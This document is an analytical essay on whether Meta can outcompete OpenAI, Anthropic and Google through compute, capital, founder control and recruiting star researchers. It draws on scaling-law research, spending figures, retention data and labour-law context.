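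Compute could also become harder to rent. At the end of 2025 the five labs in the table probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so any of them could grow by outbidding other users. In an illustration from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute, their share grows by a third every year, and they have about 80% within five years. After that, a leading lab could expand quickly only by taking compute from another leading lab, and labs that own chips or have long contracts for them would be much safer than the others.

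For now, computing power doesn't support a claim that one company is strictly unique. No developer has a kind of compute that its main rivals can't get. Google comes closest to having an amount they can't match, but it leases much of that to them. Computing power can still give a company a head start, because a developer that already has power, sites and chips can move months or years before one that must wait for them.

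### Profits or other people's money

Zuckerberg based his claim strictly on money, and Meta has spent on the scale he implied. *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* (Forlini, 2026) puts Meta's planned capital spending for 2026 at $145 billion, about double the 2025 figure. In October, Meta raised the bottom of its planned range to $135 billion, according to *Meta’s $74.5 Billion Fourth-Quarter Revenue Midpoint Exceeds Analysts’ Average* (EconoTimes, 2026).

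The spending has begun to reduce Meta's profits. Meta (2026) reported revenue of $64.6 billion for the third quarter, up 26% on the year before, but its costs rose by 68%. Operating profit fell by 37% to $13 billion, and the operating margin halved from 40% to 20%. Gerut (2026), in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes part of the fall to billions of dollars in legal settlements. Meta can't double its capital spending every year from shrinking profits, and it has started to bring in outside money. External investors will own part of Hyperion, one of its largest planned data centres, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. Meta also rents compute from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave.

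Anthropic has no advertising business, but investors have given it a comparable amount of money. Mowshowitz calculates that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) found that only two companies outside banking, Google and Berkshire Hathaway, held more cash than Anthropic at the end of June 2026. Meta therefore held less cash than one of the "smaller labs" a year after the memo.

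Anthropic has used this position to sign very large contracts. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), an amended filing of 10 November lists $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, most of them for compute, compared with $895.4 billion in an earlier filing. Of this total, $70.7 billion is due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045.

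Anthropic's $900.9 billion covers almost two decades and Meta's $145 billion a single year, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic is outspending Meta six times over. Even the $70.7 billion isn't directly comparable, because rent pays for a year's use of a chip, while a chip that Meta buys will work for several years. If Meta's purchases last five years on average, $145 billion pays for about $29 billion of capacity a year, before electricity and staff, on top of what Meta already had. Part of that will go to recommendation systems. Anthropic's payments are clearly large enough to compete.

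The two ways of paying carry different risks. If demand for AI disappoints, Meta will have too many chips but will still have a very profitable advertising business. Anthropic will still owe much of its rent, whether or not it uses the capacity. But its customers had contracted for only about $10.8 billion of future services as of June 2026, and many can cut their use or leave with little notice. Amodei said in December 2025 that the company would lose customers to competitors if it had too little compute and would be unable to pay its bills if it had too much. He said that it plans for a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects.

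Suppliers have taken on some of this risk. A company set up to buy Google's chips and lease them to Anthropic has borrowed about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic in the same month that Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Such deals let an unprofitable lab get compute it could not have financed alone, but they also mean the supplier and the lab would get into trouble together.

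Meta's profits would matter far more if outside money became hard to get. Musk has said that lenders have almost stopped financing companies with no substantial revenue apart from AI data centres, and he expects most of the more than 200 firms that rent out AI compute to fail or merge. He is not neutral, since SpaceX competes with those firms and also has its rocket and satellite businesses to rely on. If he is right, Google and Meta could keep building while labs that depend on investors had to stop. That would give Meta an advantage over OpenAI and Anthropic, but not over Google.

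### Founder control

Large bets also need someone willing to make them, which is presumably why Zuckerberg listed Meta's "company structure" among his grounds. Founders usually keep control through a class of shares with extra votes. According to SpaceX's *Form S-1* (2026), for example, the shares sold to the public carry one vote each and Musk's Class B shares carry ten. Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board, so Musk can choose the directors whose job is to supervise him. Nasdaq exempts companies controlled by one person from some governance rules, and SpaceX plans to use those exemptions.

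Meta's shareholders can sell their shares, but they can't outvote Zuckerberg, so he can keep paying for data centres and researchers through several bad years. If the operating margin halved in a year at a company without a controlling founder, shareholders could vote out the directors or threaten to, and management would probably cut spending before that happened.

The same power protected his previous large bet, on virtual worlds, for which he renamed the company in 2021. That bet lost tens of billions of dollars, and investors who thought it was a mistake could not replace him.

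Meta faces fewer checks than its founder-controlled rivals because it funds most of its spending itself. Musk controls SpaceX's shareholder votes and Anthropic's founders will largely run their company, but they still have to persuade lenders, suppliers and new investors to fund the next data centre. Zuckerberg needs their agreement for a smaller part of what he builds. Meta is therefore more likely to spend enough to compete, but also less likely to be stopped if the money is going to the wrong research.

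## How much of a capability difference computing power explains

A developer with more compute than its rivals still has to turn it into a better model. SpaceX told investors that compute correlates directly with the quality of intelligence, and Zuckerberg assumed something similar in his memo. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested the idea on 809 language models and attributed 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to training compute. This is limited support for a company that plans to win by buying chips, because the figure describes how a model reached its score, and compute may explain very little of the gap between two leading companies.

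### Scaling laws

The study builds on scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's performance from the resources used to train it. As *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) recounts, Kaplan and colleagues observed in 2020 that a language model's error in predicting text falls as a power law of its size, its training data and its training compute. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by the same proportion. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 for a modern design in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), so each tenfold increase in compute removes about a fifth of the remaining error that more training can remove.

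A developer can use extra compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of it for a larger model. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of training text should grow at the same pace, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained. A developer that knew this could train a better model with the same compute.

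A scaling law of this kind describes one training recipe at different sizes. Companies use different recipes, so comparing companies requires separating the effect of the recipe from the effect of compute.

### The "secret sauce" equation

Mertens and colleagues collected models that developers released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects. They fitted one equation to all 809:

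log-odds of score = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + model

The left-hand side is the score converted to log-odds, ln(y / (1 − y)), where y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, after a correction for lucky guesses. A score of 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.8 and 90% becomes 2.2. Log-odds have no upper limit, so a straight line can fit them even though no model can score above 100%.

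Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The study approximates it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The equation uses the logarithm of compute, so multiplying compute by a given factor has the same effect at any starting point. For example, going from one unit to ten has the same effect as going from ten to a hundred.

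The period term, which is shared by all models from the same period, takes one of three values and represents better methods that spread through the whole field. The developer term is the "secret sauce", whatever lets one company consistently get higher scores than others from the same compute. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) suggests this might consist of data that rivals lack, secret methods, or techniques that work only with the company's own combination of models and hardware. Ten large developers each have their own term, and the rest are sorted by average model size into three groups, each with a shared term. The model term is whatever remains, including specialisation, the luck of a particular training run and errors in the data.

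Dividing any of these effects by 0.79 gives the number of tenfold increases in compute that would raise the score by the same amount. Shared progress added 0.69 to the log-odds between the earliest period and the latest, equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute (10 to the power of 0.69/0.79). Small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match the most efficient developers, Nvidia and Microsoft. Efficiency also varied widely among models from a single developer, with those at the 90th percentile using compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

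Compute grew far more than any of this. The best model early in the sample, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30.2%. The best at the end, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, used about 5,000 times the training compute and scored 84.6%, a gain of 2.5 in log-odds. Compute contributed 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the difference between the two companies 0.3. The model term subtracted 1.3, because GPT-4.5 was less efficient by OpenAI's standards than Llama 2 70B was by Meta's. The 80 to 90% figure comes from a similar sum for each model on its own, in which compute made up 77% of the total for Llama 2 70B and 88% for GPT-4.5.

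### A worked example

A model that scores 50% has log-odds of 0. Doubling its training compute adds 0.79 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.24, to the log-odds, which raises the score to 56%. Ten times the compute adds 0.79, which raises the score to 69%.

These figures may overstate the effect of computing power at the frontier, because 0.79 is an average over models of every size. For the 61 larger models from major developers, Mertens and colleagues found a coefficient of only 0.47.

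| Training compute | Score at 0.79 (all models) | Score at 0.47 (larger models, major developers) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 53% | 52% |
| 2 times | 56% | 54% |
| 3 times | 59% | 56% |
| 10 times | 69% | 61% |
| 100 times | 83% | 72% |

A company would need 57 times as much compute to raise a model's score from 50% to 80% through compute alone at the higher coefficient, and about 900 times as much at the lower one. Doubling compute also adds fewer percentage points near the top of the scale, and a model that already scores 90% gains less than two.

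### From one model's score to the gap between rivals

If two companies train models with equal compute, compute can't explain any difference between the models' scores, even if it accounts for 88% of each score.

The study also breaks down the differences between models. Compute explains less of these, accounting for 32% of the variation across all 809 models and 45% across those from major developers. Even these shares are probably too high for differences between leading companies' models. In the full sample, models near the top of the compute range used 1,321 times as much as models near the bottom, and a factor can explain much more when it varies that much.

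Leading companies differ by far less in compute. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had roughly 1.7 times as much as Meta's AI lab. If the same ratio held for their training runs, and Meta's model scored 50%, OpenAI's extra compute would raise its model's score to about 55%, or 53% at the lower coefficient. The 41-fold spread among models from one developer is equivalent to the difference between 50% and 78%. Part of that spread comes from specialised models and bad data, so the effect of a good or bad training run is smaller, but it could be much smaller and still matter more than a 1.7-fold difference in compute.

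The developer terms are too uncertain to show which leading company has the best recipe. The 61-fold advantage is over small developers. Compared with those same developers, xAI is estimated to be about 13 times as efficient, OpenAI 10, Anthropic 9, Google 6 and Meta 5, so the five are within a factor of three of one another. But the range within one standard error of OpenAI's estimate runs from 1.4 to 79 times.

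The ranking also depends heavily on the sample. OpenAI is about twice as efficient as Meta in the full data, but about 30 times as efficient among the larger models. The largest models come from only a few companies, so if the equation attributes less of their scores to compute, it has to attribute more to the companies. Sixty-one models are too few to tell reliably which split is right. Someone could therefore cite the larger models to argue that Meta's problem was its methods, or the full sample to argue that methods hardly differ.

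The ranking of the leading models changes with the subject, which is another reason to doubt that compute decides it. In September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on a broad index of capability. Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 by three points in software engineering. A difference in total training compute can't explain a lead that reverses between two subjects, but a difference in what the companies trained their models to do could.

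### Weaknesses in the evidence

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the training compute of their largest models. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. The estimate for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ operations, eight times that of Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run at about 5 × 10²⁶. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than Grok 4, frontier compute grew at most about 630-fold over the sample. Assuming the coefficient stays the same, compute would then have contributed about 2.2 of the 2.5 gain in log-odds, rather than more than the whole gain as the LifeArchitect.ai estimate implies.

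Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the LifeArchitect.ai figures. That left DeepSeek V3 as the best model and reduced compute's contribution to 1.5, about twice that of shared progress rather than four times. Compute remains the largest factor in frontier progress, but the size of its share depends on numbers that outsiders have to guess.

A subtler problem is that companies choose how much compute to use. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, raised this problem with an earlier study, but it applies here too. A company normally tests a recipe on small models and then decides how large a training run to pay for. If it gives the most compute to its best recipes, a regression will overstate the effect of compute by including gains that came from the recipe. A regression can also understate the effect of compute, because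 a company with excellent methods may beat its competitors with a modest training run and see no need for a larger one.

Whitfill simulated both cases with real dataset sizes. When the true rate of progress was 45% a year, a moderate correlation between data and methods made it look like 16.5% or 93%, depending on the correlation's direction. The developer terms in the "secret sauce" equation remove constant differences between companies but not differences between one company's own recipes, which Mertens and colleagues found to be large.

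The study also understates how much compute contributes, because it counts only the compute for the finished model, although labs use much of their compute for experiments. A company with more chips can test more ideas and find a better recipe. The equation treats that recipe as secret sauce, even though the company used compute to find it. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but that its total development, including experiments, probably used more. OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

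MMLU-Pro is only one test, and it mostly measures academic knowledge. On a set of hard mathematics problems, compute still accounted for about three-quarters of the best models' scores. But shared progress was 11-fold, compared with 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro, and the spread within a developer was 186-fold, compared with 41-fold. Methods seem to matter more when a company targets a particular skill, as most developers now do with programming and mathematics.

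### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

The data end in March 2025, and companies have since changed how they build models. They now spend heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that succeeds, and they rely on reasoning models, which use more compute for each answer. The study's formula covers neither, so Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models. They report that including them makes frontier progress less dependent on scale, though scale remains the largest factor.

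GPT-4.5 shows why companies changed course. It was a very large, conventionally trained model, and Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. OpenAI then focused on the later stages of training. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the resulting GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. In the equation, better methods made up for the difference in compute, though Epoch AI warns that this may not reflect a genuine efficiency gain.

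Compute still matters in reinforcement learning, which seems to have its own scaling laws. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* found that the best model size and training settings follow predictable power laws in training compute. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the compute in both stages and fitted a law for how initial training affects what a model later gains from reinforcement learning. This suggests that a company can't skip the expensive initial training. Neither paper compares companies, so the effect of these laws on the gap between rivals is still unknown.

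The compute a model uses while answering can also change its score. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) gave frontier models more compute on seven difficult benchmarks. Scores rose considerably on research-level mathematics, the broad exam Humanity's Last Exam and cybersecurity, but much less on health questions and software engineering. A company with spare chips can therefore get better results on some tests without improving its model, but so can anyone willing to pay for the computing time.

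### Algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress lets developers get more capability from a given amount of compute. If improvements spread quickly to everyone, they give no company an edge. If one company keeps them to itself, it can lead without having the most chips. If they work best in very large training runs, they add to the advantage of whoever has the most compute.

The 7.5-fold gain in the "secret sauce" study equals about 3.5 times a year, measured between the midpoints of the earliest and latest periods. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard earlier estimate, which is close at 3 times a year. The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the study's estimates are probably too rough to track shared progress. Its estimate for the middle period is already as high as for the last, which, taken literally, would mean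 that shared progress stopped in mid-2024.

Other estimates range widely:

- Patel and Han, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), trained small models with the public recipes and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. They found a gain of 1.57 times a year. Better data gave a 12-fold gain over the whole period and better recipes a 3.7-fold gain.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models that reached similar capability at different dates. The yearly gains ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a central estimate of about 10.
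- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracked the least compute that any model had needed to reach a given score. MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation.

They differ partly because they measure different things. Patel and Han looked only at the initial training of very small models, while MIRI asked how little computing power a latecomer needs to match a level that someone else has already reached. Epoch AI's review of the literature puts the figure at about 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that it is between 2 and 50. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) used this number to model whether AI could speed up its own development, and found it to be the largest source of uncertainty in his results.

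A company could keep gains from better data secret more easily than a new model design, since it can release a model without its training data. But Patel and Han caution that careful data selection may help large models less than small ones. They also point out that much research on model design has made enormous training runs possible, a benefit that isn't counted as efficiency.

Gundlach and colleagues argue that the gains depend on scale. They removed individual innovations from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most innovations saved less than half the compute, and together they came to less than a tenfold gain. The exception was the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the Transformer, whose advantage grew with the amount of compute. They extrapolate that, at the scale of 2023 training runs, this move was worth about a 350-fold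 increase in compute. The switch to Chinchilla scaling was worth another 3.7-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct.

On this view, better methods have helped developers with large budgets much more than small ones. The evidence is thin, since the largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. Mertens and colleagues looked for the same effect by letting the value of compute change over time, and found that it rose in later periods, but by too little to rule out chance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests instead that researchers found methods suited to large training runs because their runs kept getting larger. Developers short of compute might find methods suited to smaller runs.

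Either way, this gives OpenAI or Google a much larger advantage over a university than over each other. The large developers all use Transformers, have read the Chinchilla paper, and can use methods that need enormous training runs.

### A tenfold difference

Larger gaps in compute are much harder to overcome. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) concludes that companies in their position probably can't make up the difference through efficiency. Developers with plenty of compute also have excellent researchers, can run more experiments and can copy whatever smaller rivals publish. An efficiency improvement that helps both sides equally leaves a tenfold gap unchanged. Epoch AI does not rule out an upset, especially after a breakthrough as large as reasoning models.

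This fits the "secret sauce" results well. Compute largely determines which companies can compete at the frontier, but it is a much weaker predictor of which of them will be ahead. For compute to support Zuckerberg's claim, Meta would need about ten times the compute of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its lab had less than OpenAI at the end of 2025.

Meta's results show how much capability can depend on methods rather than computing power. *Introducing Muse Spark* (Meta, 2026) reports that the company spent nine months rebuilding its initial training process, including the model design and the choice of data. Based on tests with small models, it says the new process reaches the capabilities of Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's 2025 model, with less than a tenth of the compute. By comparison, if Meta's lab had taken over all the compute that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI were using at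 the end of 2025, it would have had only about six times as much as before. Llama 4 was a weak starting point, so much of the gain probably came from acquiring knowledge that rivals already had and that chips alone had not given Meta.

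## Talent: whether hiring leading researchers creates an advantage

In 2025 Meta tried to learn its rivals' methods by hiring the people who knew them. Its models have improved a lot since then. But some of its best-known recruits have already left, and its competitors also hire from one another.

### Meta's recruitment in 2025

Of the eleven researchers in Zuckerberg's memo, seven came from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind, one from Anthropic and one from the voice-AI start-up Sesame. Together they had worked on most of the steps in building a model. Jack Rae had led DeepMind's work on Chinchilla, the model behind the scaling rule of the same name. Shengjia Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and GPT-4, and had run OpenAI's work on synthetic data, which is training material that models produce. Joel Pobar had worked at Anthropic on running finished models, after eleven years at Meta. According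 to Fortune (2025), more than a dozen former OpenAI employees had joined Meta's AI unit in the two months to late July, and Meta had by then made Zhao the new lab's chief scientist.

The $14.3 billion Scale AI deal brought in Alexandr Wang, but it also gave Meta 49% of his company, as eWeek's *Meta’s New Superintelligence Division* notes, so the money wasn't only for hiring him. The best-known figure for individual offers, signing bonuses of up to $100 million, comes from Sam Altman, who was losing staff to Meta and had a motive to make its offers look excessive. Meta disputed the figure. According to 凤凰网's *小扎7亿重金挖来，华人AI大牛要离职创业，探索对人类未来至关重要的事* (2026), the company said a few people in leadership roles might get that much in total, but not as a signing bonus. The same article cites a Wired report of packages worth up to $300 million over four years.

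These sums are small next to the cost of compute. If all eleven researchers had received $300 million over four years, they would have cost Meta $825 million a year, or about 0.6% of the $145 billion it planned for capital spending in 2026. A team that made the hardware 1% more productive would have been worth the money. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also have enormous compute budgets, so they have as much reason as Meta to pay such salaries.

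### Who left Meta

The first departures from Meta Superintelligence Labs came within weeks. Ethan Knight resigned from its core team, TBD Lab, after less than a month and went back to OpenAI. Avi Verma also returned to OpenAI (The Decoder, *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks*, 2025), and Rishabh Agarwal left too. Meta told Quiroz-Gutierrez that neither Verma nor Agarwal had ever started work in the core team (*Mark Zuckerberg says this Superintelligence Labs team has a flat leadership structure*, 2025).

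Other senior people left Meta in 2026. Ruoming Pang, who had led the team building Apple's AI models before Meta hired him, went to OpenAI in February. Jiahui Yu, one of the eleven in the memo, announced in August that he was leaving to start a company after fourteen months at Meta, where he worked on models that handle images and sound as well as text. In September, Albergotti (2026) reported in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, citing one unnamed source, that Tulloch, among the highest-paid employees in the technology industry, was leaving too. He had joined less than a year earlier and had delayed leaving until Meta launched its new Muse models and assistant.

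These cases can't be used to calculate a departure rate, because journalists report when a famous researcher leaves but not when one stays. They also don't show that the hiring failed, since Yu and Tulloch both stayed long enough to help Meta release new models. The first, Muse Spark, put the company back in competition with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, though Gizmodo's *Meta’s First AI Model From Its Superintelligence Lab Doesn’t Exactly Spark Joy* said it wasn't yet challenging for first place in most categories. Fourteen months of a researcher's work may be enough for a company that needs to catch up.

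Meta can also replace people. In August 2026 it hired Luke Metz, whose recent career shows how freely researchers move. *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (Fried, 2026) reports that he left OpenAI in 2024 for Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, rejoined OpenAI in early 2026, and moved to Meta a few months later.

### Retention at the leading laboratories

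Two firms that track careers provide broader data. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports retention figures from the venture capital firm SignalFire (2025), and the website OODA Loop reports hiring ratios from the same firm. Zeki Data shared its analysis with Nolan (2026), who reported it in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

| Company | Share of staff still there after two years (SignalFire) | Engineers hired per departure, 2025 (SignalFire) | Researchers and advanced engineers hired per departure (Zeki) |
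|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 2.7 | 22 (2025) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 78% | 1.2 | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 2.2 | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 2.1 | 3 (2025) |

The two-year figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, so they don't describe the lab Meta set up in 2025. Meta also laid off more than 20,000 people in 2022 and 2023, which may have lowered its figure. The hiring ratios are more recent. Both firms rank the companies in the same order, but they count different jobs and disagree widely on the size of the differences. Zeki follows 20,900 people at ten companies and leaves out managers, executives and non-technical staff. It relies on public information and may miss some people.

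A fast-growing company will also have a high ratio even if its staff leave at an ordinary rate. Zeki estimates that since 2022 the number of researchers and engineers has grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. Combining this growth with the ratios suggests that Anthropic loses the equivalent of 7% of its starting staff in a year, and OpenAI about 21%. This is rough because it applies average growth over several years to a single year's ratio. Anthropic still does better, but by a factor of about three rather than four.

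Anthropic also does well in other hiring data. According to TechRepublic, engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. Of the people who left DeepMind in the year before August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

Anthropic achieved this although Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's highest offers because he thought doing so would be unfair to equally talented colleagues. If people stay for reasons other than pay, a competitor can't hire them just by offering more money. This is more likely to be a lasting talent advantage than Meta's hiring spree, but it may be partly temporary. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reports that some researchers want shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before the companies go public, an attraction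 that will disappear once they do. Researchers may also prefer whichever company is ahead, in which case good retention is partly a result of a capability lead and could end with it.

### What a researcher brings, and what the old employer keeps

The case for hiring stars rests on tacit knowledge, meaning things people know how to do but can't fully write down. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers offer more than papers and code, because they can judge which ideas are worth pursuing, have run enormous experiments, and attract other good scientists. Few companies can afford a frontier training run, so few people have learned from supervising one. A developer without such people could waste months and a great deal of compute on mistakes a competitor has already made.

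Secrecy makes leading researchers more valuable to rivals, because the less a company publishes, the more its rivals learn from hiring its staff. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had begun holding back some strategically sensitive papers for six months and had made its internal review stricter. But Nolan reports that DeepMind's recruitment worsened around the time it tightened these rules. Researchers who wanted to publish may have become less willing to work there, and some may have left with knowledge the rules were meant to protect.

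Google's experience also shows the weakness of the case. It paid more than $2 billion to bring back Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer, along with part of the team at his start-up Character.AI. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026, less than two years later. In the same week John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was going to Anthropic. In August Google's long-time chief scientist Jeff Dean and three other prominent researchers left to found a company. If a researcher's knowledge is valuable because nobody else has it, the employer can lose it whenever the researcher resigns.

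When a researcher changes companies, the old employer usually keeps much of what they know. When Zhao left OpenAI for Meta, many people who had worked with him on the same models stayed. Meta learned some of what OpenAI knew, and OpenAI still knew most of it. Hiring from rivals helps a company that is behind far more than one that is ahead, because the leader has less to learn from them. But a researcher's judgment about future research leaves with them. A few people with exceptional judgment could therefore put a company ahead, but only while they stay.

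Hiring can do much more damage to a small competitor. By April 2026, five of Thinking Machines' founding group had gone to Meta, three to OpenAI and one to xAI, according to The Next Web (2026). Murati had raised $2 billion, but Fortune (2026) points out that even well-funded start-ups can't match the largest companies' pay for many employees. So Meta may be able to put a start-up out of contention by hiring its staff, but it can't do this to OpenAI or Google, which can afford to hire replacements from Meta.

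### Non-compete agreements and trade secrets

Employers in many industries can slow such moves with non-compete agreements, which bar employees from working for a rival for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has refused to enforce most of these agreements since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with exceptions mainly for people who sell a business or leave a partnership. Since 2024 the law has also covered agreements that employees signed in other states. California courts also won't block a move merely because the employee would struggle to avoid using the old employer's secrets in the new job.

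The rule helped Meta hire from its competitors, but it also makes it hard for Meta to stop its own researchers from leaving. DeepMind, however, is based in London, and English courts enforce non-competes they consider reasonable. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's rivals were using strict non-competes as well as high pay to keep researchers. Jumper reportedly has to take a year of garden leave, during which a departing employee stays on the payroll but can't start the new job. If AI methods become several times more efficient each year, as most estimates suggest, part of what a researcher knows will be out of date by the end of that year.

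Trade-secret law still applies in California, but it protects confidential information, such as source code or a recipe for training data, not a person's general skill. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI employees to obtain secrets about the Grok models and data centres. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026, finding that xAI had described misconduct by its former employees but had not plausibly shown any by OpenAI itself. She allowed xAI to file a new version. Apple accuses OpenAI more directly in its own lawsuit, alleging that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates. Axios reports that more than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI.

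A company may be able to stop a rival from using stolen files, but it is much less likely to stop a former employee from using what they remember, such as that a certain kind of experiment never works. That knowledge may be more useful than the files.

### Whether stars perform as well elsewhere

A company that hires a star assumes that the person will perform as well in the new job. Boris Groysberg, Linda-Eling Lee and Ashish Nanda tested this on Wall Street in *Can They Take It With Them?* (2008). They followed 1,052 star stock analysts at 78 investment banks between 1988 and 1996, using an annual ranking that the magazine Institutional Investor compiles from professional investors' votes. Analysts who changed banks did worse immediately, and the decline lasted at least five years. In a 2004 article on the same research, Groysberg, Nanda and Nitin Nohria put the average drop at about 20%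 and found that about 36% of the stars left their new bank within three years.

The decline was largest for analysts who moved alone or joined a weaker bank. Those who moved between equally good banks did worse for about two years, while those who brought colleagues along or joined a better bank had no significant decline. This suggests that a good part of an analyst's success came from the firm and the team. The study can't rule out that some analysts moved because they already expected to do worse. Investors' votes also partly measure an analyst's visibility, which a famous bank can increase.

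AI researchers probably depend on their employers even more than analysts do, because they need the company's software, data, chips and colleagues to train a model. Their performance should therefore carry over less well when they change companies. But Meta hired seven people from OpenAI at about the same time, which resembles moving as a team. Meta could offer them a great deal of compute, but its methods were weaker than OpenAI's, so it is hard to say whether they were joining a better or a worse firm. A 20% drop in performance also matters less to the hiring company than to the star, since someone at 80% of their former level may still be much better than anyone the company had before.

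Concentrating top researchers in one team may also cause problems. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 2011 study of Wall Street research teams which found that, past a certain point, adding top performers made results slightly worse. TBD Lab had about 50 members in September 2025, and Zuckerberg described it as a "group science project" with very little hierarchy and no deadlines from him. Muse Spark is evidence against the idea that the group had too many top researchers to work well, but nobody can observe how a team with fewer of them would have done.

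*Superstar Extinction* (2010), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Jialan Wang, examines the loss of a star rather than the hiring of one. It covers 112 eminent life scientists who died prematurely and unexpectedly, and compares their collaborators' later publications with those of similar scientists whose star collaborators were still alive. Sudden deaths, unlike job changes, are not chosen, so this design avoids much of the selection problem in the Wall Street study. After a star's death, collaborators published 5 to 8% less, adjusted for quality, and the decline was lasting. It was greater for people working on closely related ideas, but working in the same place mattered less.

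If a departure had the same effect on every other member of a 50-person lab, the lab would lose the star's work plus the output of two and a half to four other members, a serious but not crippling loss. The comparison is loose because these academics worked in small groups and published their results, whereas a frontier lab has hundreds of people working on one model. A researcher who resigns also starts helping a competitor. But the star's former colleagues keep the code and the records of past experiments, and the company can hire someone else.

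### AI that does research

Laboratories are trying to automate more of AI research while also paying extraordinary sums for a few people to direct it. These two strategies can be consistent. Suppose a project takes 100 days, with 80 spent writing code and running experiments and 20 spent deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, the project takes 28 days, and human judgment takes up 71% of that time, up from 20%. A researcher who can do the judgment work in half the time would shorten the original project by 10% and the automated one by 36%. On this view, automation makes the best researchers more valuable, though probably not those whose main skill is writing code.

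Good judgment could matter less when experiments are easy to run, because a team with mediocre judgment can try a hundred ideas and keep the few that work. Compute limits this approach. AI can write the code for a large training run in minutes, but the run still takes many chips and many days. Good judgment should therefore keep its value longest in experiments that take too much compute to repeat.

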